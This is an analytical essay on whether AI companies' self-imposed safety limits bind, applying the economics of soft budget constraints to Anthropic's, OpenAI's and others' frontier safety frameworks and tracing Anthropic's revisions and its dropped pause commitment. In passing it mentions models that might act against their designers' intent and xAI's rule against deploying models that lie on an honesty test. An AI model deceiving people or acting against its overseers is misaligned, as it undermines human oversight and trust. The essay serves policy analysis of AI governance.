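# Do self-imposed AI safety limits hold when everyone expects them to be relaxed?

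## What limits have AI companies set for themselves?

A self-imposed AI safety limit is a company's own rule that it will not train, keep running or release a model unless it has met some condition. Usually the condition is that the company's protections against misuse, theft or loss of control are good enough for the model's abilities. Companies publish these rules in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

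All three are frontier AI companies, meaning that they train models at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. In training, a company uses specialised chips to adjust a model to very large amounts of data, which gives the model its abilities. The company then deploys the model by letting people use it, often its own staff first and then the public. A model's compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training it. More compute and better algorithms have both tended to produce more capable models, and Anthropic used the word "scaling" for growth by either route in the first version of its policy.

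A company that sells access to its best model loses money by holding it back. Companies promise to do so anyway mainly because the abilities customers pay for are often the dangerous ones. A model that can help a biologist fix a failed experiment may also help someone grow a pathogen. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its policy, it expected more capable models to bring great economic and social value along with increasingly severe risks. It considered two kinds of catastrophe: people misusing a model, for instance to make bioweapons, and a model causing destruction by acting on its own against its designers' intent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

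Publishing a promise also helps safety staff, who compete for people and money with work that earns revenue, because they can point to a public requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists this effect among the policy's past successes. A published rule may also encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, a hope Anthropic expresses in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, though otherwise critical, concedes that there was a fair argument for letting companies set their own rules first, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up.

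### How the practice spread

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals, a research group, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* reproduces the group's definition, under which a policy specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

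That same month, the practice of a few firms became closer to an industry norm at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. According to Gallagher, each major US AI company promised world leaders there that it would maintain and follow a safety framework, with risk tiers that would trigger specific protections. The pledges were voluntary, and each company could choose its own tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by late 2025.

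### Three kinds of threshold

A limit's threshold is the point at which it starts to apply. Companies have based thresholds on compute, capability and deployment risk.

A compute threshold is the easiest to check, since a company knows how much computing it has bought and used. From October 2024 Anthropic had to run a comprehensive round of tests whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or once six months' worth of improvements made after the main training had accumulated. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware. If a developer uses three times as much computing and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. A model could cross this threshold without being dangerous. The trigger no longer applies. Under the version of the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to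 six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices", people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must be counterfactual, meaning more than the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical, the higher level, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention.

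Nobody can test for this directly without making a weapon, so OpenAI uses proxies. Its tests cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and check, for example, whether the model can troubleshoot the laboratory work. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold, but its finding also depends on a judgement of all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

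A deployment threshold bars a company from releasing a model that gets a specified result. The clearest example comes from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with the score can apply the rule. However, the rule appears to have let xAI keep training a model that failed, and it depends on how well MASK measures honesty, since a model might be honest on the test and dishonest elsewhere.

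A company can set a limit using something it can measure exactly, such as compute or a score on one test, but these measures are only loosely connected to the harm the limit is meant to prevent. A threshold such as "helps a novice build a weapon" describes the harm more directly, but reasonable people can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed it. A company can therefore loosen a vague threshold in practice without changing its wording.

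### What happens when a model crosses one

Most frameworks take an "if-then" form, in which certain protections must be in place if a model reaches a threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also recommends that companies set thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each, and be ready to pause if those measures are missing. The aim is for companies to make these decisions before they have a finished model and a launch date.

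Suppose OpenAI has a new model that may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The April 2025 framework sets out the following steps.

1. OpenAI tests the model before release. It uses a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the strongest available settings, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, compares the results with the threshold. If the evidence is thin it can ask for more, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help.
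3. If the model has reached High, OpenAI needs safeguards. A second report lists the ways in which the harm could come about, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works. Protections might include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask for, checking who they are, and guarding the model against theft.
4. If the safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the model waits. The panel can recommend stronger safeguards, or a different form of release that would need fewer of them.

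At the Critical level, OpenAI already needs sufficient safeguards while it is developing a model, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough, and its stated policy was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* explains that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

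Anthropic's original policy had the same form but stated the consequences more explicitly. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, with stricter protections at each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the protections for the next level were not ready in time. This was a pause commitment, a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic considered it perhaps the most notable part of the policy but dropped it in February 2026.

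In both cases, the "then" part of the commitment was partly unspecified for the highest levels. Biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels concerned systems that nobody had built. Anthropic admitted that it was "building the airplane while flying it" and chose to define the higher levels later. That was sensible given how little was known, but it means that the people who eventually define those levels may do so when a model is nearly finished, which the if-then form was supposed to avoid.

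### Who decides, and who can change the rule

Each framework divides the company's safety work among several people. The table compares OpenAI's arrangements from April 2025 with Anthropic's from July 2026.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and write the report | Company staff, with outside testers in some cases | Company staff, usually with outside feedback |
| Review the report | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff; external reviewers in some cases |
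| Decide whether to go ahead | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Check the decision | The board may reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, and must approve some decisions |
| Change the framework | The chief executive or a delegate, after the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

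The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic staff member in charge of carrying out the policy and deciding what it means when that requires judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that elects part of Anthropic's board. Anthropic must consult the Trust before changing the policy. It needs approval from both the Trust and the board when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

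OpenAI's panel has limited power. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them, and OpenAI states that the panel has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's rules also include a competitor clause, which allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic has somewhat more outside scrutiny. About once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own main procedures, and for its most capable models it must submit a risk report to external reviewers if the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release. So at both companies the final decision is made internally, mostly by executives who are also responsible for revenue, and the strongest check on them is a board that can change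 the rule as well as enforce it.

Other frameworks leave still more open. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores cover what companies have written down rather than how they behave. Most companies write that they "may consider" large steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept.

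The companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of its versions. Counting the one from July 2026, there have been nine in under three years, five of them in 2026. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced another revision. Frequent changes do not prove bad faith. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That may well have been the right decision. But outsiders who see only that the interval has doubled, and employees who wonder whether next year's deadline is real, cannot easily tell whether the new rule is better or just more convenient.

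Economists call a spending limit a soft budget constraint when it does not bind because the spender expects a rescue. An AI company's limit may be weak in a similar way, because the company can excuse itself from waiting. Expectations about what the company will do affect how urgently employees build safeguards, how soon investors count on revenue from the next model, whether rivals hold back too, and whether governments see a need to legislate. How much can the limit achieve if all of them expect the company to relax it?

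## Why does expecting a limit to be relaxed weaken it?

In 1970s Hungary, state-owned firms had to cover their costs from sales, at least on paper. When one ran out of money, the state paid it a subsidy, postponed its taxes, rescheduled its loans or lent it more on easy terms. Hardly any firm had to shut. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System*, gives an average of 26 closures a year between 1976 and 1982, and many of those firms closed for reasons other than money.

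Managers who expected money from a ministry had less reason to do the unpleasant work of cutting costs or finding new customers, and they planned accordingly. Kornai compares the arrangement to an insurance policy that pays for all damage, which gives the policyholder little reason to prevent any. Economists call this moral hazard. *Market Socialism Revisited* (Kornai, 1991) describes how managers could threaten as well as plead. They could point out that the economy was short of goods and needed their output, and that they could not dismiss their workers.

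Kornai named this condition the soft budget constraint. A constraint can be soft even in a year when the state rescues nobody, because managers act on the rescue they expect. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) tied softness to the "subjective probability" that somebody else will cover the overspending. That probability is the softness, σ, which runs from 0 for a hard limit to 1 for a fully soft one. A later study with the same title (Kornai, 2014) adds that the syndrome develops once people expect to be rescued, and that single bailouts do not produce it.

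Hungary in the early 1990s offers a rough test of this idea. After communism fell, the country cut its subsidies from 12% of national income to under 3% and brought in a modern bankruptcy law. Creditors and others filed more than 10,000 requests for liquidation in 1992 alone. Firms that had lost their markets in the old communist trading bloc quickly found new ones, and the share of exports going to the European Community doubled in a very short time. Kornai counts this as the most spectacular result of the tougher discipline. But the firms lost their old customers at about the same time as they lost state support, and either loss might have driven them to change. The discipline also contributed to a fall in production, and unemployment rose above 12%.

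### Why the rescuer gives in

Kornai's explanation was mostly political. A party-state that owned nearly everything was also responsible for it, so it could not let a firm fail. But that does not fully explain why a rescuer who dislikes losses and has publicly promised no bailouts still pays.

Schaffer (1989), in *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship*, treated the question as a game in which the order of moves matters. The state promises a firm's staff a bonus only if the firm performs well, and the staff then decide how hard to work. If the firm does badly, the state must decide whether to withhold the bonus after the work is already done. Withholding it would not recover any lost output and would make the staff poorer, so a state that cares about them at all pays the bonus anyway. The staff can foresee this, so they work less hard. This is a commitment problem,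 because the state does best to promise strictness in advance but no longer benefits from keeping that promise when the time comes.

Private banks also lend to people they would rather not ruin, but they do let borrowers fail. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, point out that the early models did not explain why central planners find it so much harder to keep their word. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, offered an explanation based on money already spent.

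In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank to fund a project. A good project needs one payment to complete, and a poor one needs two. The entrepreneur knows from the start which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has made the first payment and can't recover it. The bank can promise never to make a second payment, but both sides can agree to cancel that promise later if doing so suits them both.

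*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) generalizes the model so that the rescuer can be a government or a bank. Each payment is 1, and the other quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| R_p | Money a poor project earns if the rescuer pays to finish it | 0.5 |
| B_p | The manager's personal gain from a finished project, such as pay, standing or a better next job | 0.8 |
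| E_p | Gain to anyone else the rescuer cares about, such as workers who keep their jobs | 0.3 |
| R_L | Money the rescuer gets back by halting the project halfway | 0.2 |
| B_L | The manager's personal gain from a halted project, which is negative because she has lost time and standing | −0.2 |
| σ | The probability, in the manager's eyes, of a rescue | Varies |

Take the manager first. If she never submits her poor project, she gets 0. If she submits it, she gets B_p with probability σ and B_L otherwise. She therefore goes ahead if σB_p + (1 − σ)B_L is at least 0, which rearranges to:

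σ ≥ −B_L / (B_p − B_L)

The rescuer decides later, when the project is half finished and needs another payment. Rescue is the better choice if:

R_p + B_p + E_p − 1 > R_L + B_L

The left-hand side is everything the finished project brings, minus the second payment. The right-hand side is what would remain if the project were halted. Neither side includes the first payment, because the rescuer has lost it either way.

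It does matter to whether anyone should have started. Over its whole life a poor project uses two payments, so it was never worth starting if:

R_p + B_p + E_p < 2

The only difference between these two calculations is that the first payment has already been spent. If a poor project's total gains fall between 1 + R_L + B_L and 2, nobody should start it, but once it is under way, no rescuer will want to stop it.

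### A worked example

With the values in the table, finishing the project brings 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.6. Subtracting the second payment of 1 leaves 0.6 from a rescue. A halt leaves 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the rescuer pays.

Over its whole life, though, the project brings in 1.6 and uses up 2, for a loss of 0.4. Halting it halfway would have been worse, with a loss of 1. Never starting would have been best, with no loss, but the rescuer learns that the project is poor only after it has started.

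The manager submits the project once σ, the probability she assigns to a rescue, reaches 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2. She therefore goes ahead even if she expects the rescuer to refuse four times out of five. She would gain much more from a rescue than she would lose from a halt, so a limit that the rescuer usually enforces may still fail to deter her.

Funders back such projects because they look just like good ones at the start. If a good project gained 0.6 overall, a funder who backed both kinds would still gain on average as long as more than 40% of projects were good.

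Suppose that any rescue lowers the rescuer's payoff by a further 0.7, perhaps through a fine. Rescue is then worth 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and a halt is worth 0, so the rescuer halts. A manager who knows this sets σ at 0 and expects to lose 0.2 by submitting, so she doesn't submit her project and the penalty is never applied. The penalty works only because she knows about it beforehand and the rescuer cannot waive it.

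A smaller penalty can be worse than none. At 0.5, rescue is still worth 0.1, so the rescuer pays, managers go on submitting poor projects, and each one now loses 0.9 where it used to lose 0.4. (This assumes that the penalty is a real loss and does not simply move money to somebody else.)

Managers will seldom know the penalty exactly. If they think it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, they will expect a rescue whenever it is below 0.6, so σ is 0.6. That is three times the level at which they go ahead. To bring σ below 0.2, the rescuer has to convince them that the chance of a penalty below 0.6 is less than one in five.

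Another idea is to punish the manager instead. Suppose she now loses 0.8 if her project is halted. She will then submit only if σ is at least 0.5. But this rescuer also counts her welfare, so a halt is now worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and rescue beats it by 1.2. The fine of 0.7 is no longer enough to stop a rescue. Dewatripont and Maskin raise the related difficulty that a threat to jail poor entrepreneurs may not be very credible if the bank needs them to finish the project.

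### What lets a rescuer refuse

The example does not explain why some lenders do refuse. Dewatripont and Maskin compare one bank that can make both payments with two banks that can make one each. With two banks, the first has no money left when a project turns out to be poor, so the entrepreneur has to persuade the second to fund its completion. How much the project earns depends partly on how closely the first bank supervises it, which the second bank cannot observe. The first bank must also hand over part of the return, so it supervises less closely than if it kept everything. The half-finished project is therefore worth less, and completing it may no longer make financial sense. The banks then refuse only because they cannot organise a rescue that would have suited them. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and do not apply.

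Being unable to relax a limit is not always good, because it also deters excellent projects that are slow to pay off. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can settle into small banks and short-term projects even when everyone would do better with big banks and long-term ones.

Whether a project is halted also depends on who has a say. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) summarises a 1992 model by the economist D. Li in which the funder under capitalism decides alone whether to pay again, while under socialism the project continues if either the funder or the entrepreneur wants it to. Suppose, using the numbers above, that the funder cares only about its own money. It would halt the project, because finishing loses it 0.5 from that point on and halting recovers 0.2. If the manager also has a say, the funder has to pay her to agree to halt. She gains 1.0 from carrying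 on (0.8 instead of −0.2), but halting is worth only 0.7 to the funder, so it cannot afford to pay her enough and the project goes ahead.

None of these models explains why a rescuer that deals with many projects doesn't build a reputation for toughness by letting one or two fail. Maskin concedes that such a reputation might be enough to keep poor projects away, and that the models simply assume it wouldn't work. That leaves room for optimism about rescuers who face the same test repeatedly in public.

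### From state firms to AI models

Nobody appears to have published work applying this theory to AI companies' safety limits, so the application here is an analogy, not an established result. The nearest work is *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a game-theoretic model in which developers choose between safe and unsafe behaviour. They can agree in advance to be safe, which slightly lowers their payoff each round, and the agreement stands only if all the parties accept it. Anyone who agrees and then acts unsafely may face a sanction. But imposing a sanction also lowers the punisher's payoff, and one type of developer in the model keeps its own promise and never punishes anyone else. A developer that knew it was dealing with this type could break its promise without being sanctioned, so the agreement would effectively be a soft constraint.

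In the AI version of the theory, the poor project is a model that will cross a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready. The manager is whoever leads the work and asks for the computing power to train the model. This person probably knows better than the board how far behind the security work is, much as the entrepreneur knows more than the bank. Training uses up the first payment. Once tests suggest that the model has crossed the threshold, the company can hold it back, as its framework requires, or relax the rule, which is the equivalent of the rescue. It could relax the rule by moving the threshold, accepting weaker safeguards, or deciding that the test results do not mean what they seem to mean.

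Before the training run, a company may sincerely prefer not to build a model it cannot protect. After the run, the money has been spent, the model works and customers are waiting. The company can therefore break a promise that it made honestly.

Much of the effect comes before any model crosses the limit, because the expectation changes how people prepare. Security systems and monitoring take months to build. A team that believes the company will hold the model back until they are ready expects a security delay to delay the launch, so security gets people and money accordingly. If the team expects the company to relax the rule instead, security work can slip. The limit has then already lost some of its force, even though the framework's text hasn't changed.

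A model by Ilya Segal, which Maskin also summarises, takes this a step further. A monopolist is losing money but can make an investment that would turn its loss into a profit. The government values the firm's output and will pay to keep it running. Suppose the firm would earn 10 with the investment and lose 5 without it, but could bargain for a subsidy of 20 if it didn't invest. It would do better by staying inefficient, because the subsidy would leave it with 15. An AI company whose model is badly wanted by a government or a few large customers could similarly gain from reaching the launch date with its safeguards unfinished. This could happen without anyone planning it, simply because the people who allocate staff never feel much pressure to put them on safeguards.

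Expectations may also change how much others lose from a halt. The economic model treats the gains as fixed, but customers who are confident of a release will build products around it, and investors will count on the revenue. In the example with the fine of 0.7, if everyone expects a halt, the gain to others stays at 0.3, rescue is worth −0.1, and the company halts. If everyone instead expects a release, and their preparations raise the gain to others from 0.3 to 0.5, rescue is worth 0.1 and the company relaxes the rule. The company, the rule and the fine are the same in both cases, and each expectation turns out to be correct. I think the most worrying feature of the analogy is that a limit can fail mainly because people expected it to.

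Experience shapes these expectations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, which found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. To see how such evidence could move σ, suppose a company's staff think it equally likely to be strict, excusing 10% of breaches, or lenient, excusing 80%, so that σ starts at 0.45. If the company excuses the first breach they see, σ rises to 0.72. If it enforces the limit, σ falls to 0.23, which is still above the 0.2 at which managers in the example go ahead. It takes a second enforcement to bring σ below that threshold, to 0.13. The starting figures are invented, but it is plausible that a company people already doubt has to keep its limits more than once, when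 relaxing them would benefit it, before anyone plans on them holding.

A company may never get the chance to show outsiders that its limit is hard by halting a model. If the limit is completely hard, teams avoid starting models that they cannot protect, so outsiders see no halts. They would also see none if the limit were completely soft, so the absence of halts doesn't tell them which kind of limit the company has.

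### Who might excuse a breach?

A company's executives and board can change its rule or read it generously. Investors, customers and governments cannot, but they can excuse a breach by continuing to invest, continuing to buy, and leaving the company alone. They can also press for a release. Each of these groups counts as a rescuer, because a limit is firmer if any of them would penalize a breach.

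Maskin and colleagues list six motives for rescue. The table matches them to AI companies.

| Motive | With a failing firm | With an AI limit | Likeliest rescuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering an investment | A bank lends again to save part of its first loan | The company has paid for training and earns nothing from a model it holds back | Executives, board, investors |
| Paternalism | A state looks after its firms as a parent would | A government treats its leading AI companies as national assets to protect | Governments |
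| Political gain | A government saves jobs before an election | A government wants growth, or a lead over a foreign rival | Governments |
| Reputation | An official avoids admitting to a bad decision | Executives avoid admitting that they approved a model without having safeguards ready | Executives, board |
| Spillovers | One bankruptcy would drag down suppliers and banks | Other businesses have built products that depend on the next model | Customers, governments |
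| Corruption | A firm bribes the official who decides | People who decide on a release own shares that rise with it | Executives, board, investors |

The last row is the loosest match because owning shares in one's employer is legal and common, but it creates a similar conflict of interest.

The motive to recover an investment probably matters most, since people can act on it in good faith and it grows with the cost of training. Kornai saw it in socialist states, which wanted their firms to survive because they had put money into them. Concern for reputation can strengthen this motive. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev argues that officials in charge of failing state firms prefer to keep them going and gamble on a recovery, because selling them would mean recognising the loss and their own failure. An executive who has told investors to expect a model in the spring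 may be reluctant to halt for similar reasons.

If one rescuer refuses, another may step in. Around the end of communism, Hungarian firms increasingly kept going by not paying their suppliers, in effect forcing the suppliers to lend to them. Kornai reports that these forced loans grew from 14 billion forints at the end of 1987 to 197 billion in April 1992, then fell by almost half over the rest of 1992. High inflation accounts for part of the rise. Similarly, an AI company's board might refuse a public release, and a government or a large customer might then ask for private access.

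### Where the analogy strains

A bank and its borrower are separate organisations, but an AI company fills both roles because it enforces its own limit and can rewrite it. Socialist firms faced something similar in disputes with the state. Kornai describes the plaintiff, defendant and judge as all depending on the same party.

Self-imposed AI safety limits resemble the commitment problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. In one of their examples, a government would rather that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and could discourage building by refusing to pay for flood defences. But once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build. An AI company is in the same position. It set its own limit and can abandon it, so its staff, investors and rivals act on what they think it will do later.

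The two-party model still partly applies inside the company, because the people who propose an AI model for release, the executives who approve it and the board that can overrule them have different information and somewhat different goals. Li's result is relevant because the people who most want a release usually have a say in whether to relax the rule.

A bigger difference is who bears the loss. Whoever rescues a failing firm has to make the second payment themselves. A company that relaxes a safety rule may lose very little, while the added risk falls mostly on the public. Without the second payment, relaxing the rule in the worked example is worth 1.6 to the company instead of 0.6. A fine of 0.7 would then be far too small to deter the company, and the fine would have to exceed 1.6.

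This also makes the outcome worse. In the economic model, rescue is at least sensible once the first payment is gone. An AI company might relax its rule when a halt would still be better for society. If the expected harm to outsiders were 2, a release would leave the company 1.6 better off than a halt, but society as a whole 0.4 worse off. Companies do bear some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, but they could hardly bear all the harm from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

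Rescues are also harder to recognise with AI limits. A firm's accounts show when it cannot pay its bills, but a capability threshold leaves room for judgement, so a company can excuse a breach by deciding that it stayed within the limit. And sometimes the original limit was a bad one. In the economic model, everybody knows by the halfway point that the project is poor, whereas an AI company may have learned since it wrote its limit that the danger is smaller than it feared, or that a different safeguard works better.

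AI limits look easier to keep than a refusal to rescue a failing firm, because halting the firm usually means closing it, while most AI limits only require a model to wait. In the original example, if waiting six months for better safeguards were worth 0.7 to the company, it would beat a rescue worth 0.6, and no fine would be necessary. How much of the model's value survives the wait depends on competitors. In Kornai's account, competition disciplines firms by driving those that waste money out of business. But safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of ways of governing AI, points out. A company that expects a rival to release something just as good within weeks has much less to gain by waiting.

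## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

Anthropic mainly cited competition when it dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, and it relaxed the limit before finding any of its models dangerous enough to require a pause. By then the limit was nearly two and a half years old, and Anthropic had revised the policy three times.

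### The promise and its early revisions

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training, delay releases, or both, whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It expected the next level's requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. Under a footnote, Anthropic could ease the requirements for a model if the world's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could set off a "race to the bottom". GovAI notes one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor whose reckless development threatened imminent global catastrophe.

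The October 2024 version kept the promise but widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. A close reader could see that the promise now depended on rivals, but the clause was in a footnote. In March 2025, Anthropic still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

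The same revision changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The first version relied on tests fixed in advance, while the second required staff to argue from all the evidence that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company but also left more to its judgement.

Anthropic admitted at the time to four shortfalls in its first year. Two of them were that its latest round of tests had been three days late, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, a sixfold increase in scale. In both cases, Anthropic responded by loosening the rule it had broken. The new version of the policy doubled the time allowed between rounds and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic judged that none of the four shortfalls had made its models meaningfully less safe,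 which is plausible for the three-day delay.

Anthropic made two more changes in spring 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for the fourth safety level before training its first model at the third. On 31 March 2025 it dropped this promise and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels.

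On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement. ASL-3 security is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer with legitimate access who decided to sell a copy.

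Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the model out of its refusals than by theft. On this view, the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, gives a more practical reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and he thinks it would have been unrealistic, in the time they had, to protect the weights from sophisticated employees with authorised access. Both reasons may be true, but a company that narrows a requirement days before it has to meet it will look as if it is fitting the rule to whatever it has ready.

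### The 2026 versions

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic amended it four times by July. The table gives the main changes.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Pause training or release if the required safeguards are not ready | Publish safety goals and risk assessments; delay only in a few cases that depend on what rivals are doing |
| 3.1, 2 April | Treat AI research as automated if a model could compress two years of progress into one | Count a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity; state that Anthropic remains free to pause |
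| 3.2, 29 April | Obtain outside review only in narrow circumstances | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | Apply the higher biological threshold if a model significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced expert team | Apply it if a model can replace the rare world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
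| 3.4, 8 July | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest |

Not all of these changes weakened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power, and in version 3.4 Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it. But that is a statement of intent that leaves the decision until the time comes, whereas the 2023 promise was supposed to settle it beforehand.

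### What replaced the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do, whatever its rivals do, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help an expert team create a biological weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 was to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on detecting the threat. Its much more demanding recommendation to the industry was that developers make a strong argument that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get round the model's refusals reliably, or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic had presented some of these stronger measures in its old policy as things it would do by itself, but it now promises only to promote them.

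Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are "ambitious but achievable", and grade its own progress in public. One goal is to get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two other goals by launching unconventional research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but starting a research project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce. The company may change its goals, although it says it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to meet it.

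The third replacement is the risk report. Companies already published test results when they released a model, but in a risk report Anthropic has to give an overall assessment. It must say which disasters it has considered, how well its protections work against each, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use. If a model poses significant risk, Anthropic has to say so even when rivals' models are equally risky.

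Outside reviewers are meant to make these reports more credible. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report almost unredacted. But when version 3.0 took effect, none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to require a review. Anthropic was running trial reviews, and Karnofsky admits that the threshold for requiring one should ideally have been somewhat lower.

Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back future models until they had stronger safeguards. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

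### The company's reasons

Besides competition, Anthropic cited unclear evidence about risk. In 2023, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

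The political climate had also become less favorable to the commitment. Governments were prioritizing growth and competitiveness, and the United States had made little progress on federal safety regulation. Some of the safeguards the policy implied for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

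Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Fewer people might have noticed that change, since the promise to pause would have stayed in the policy.

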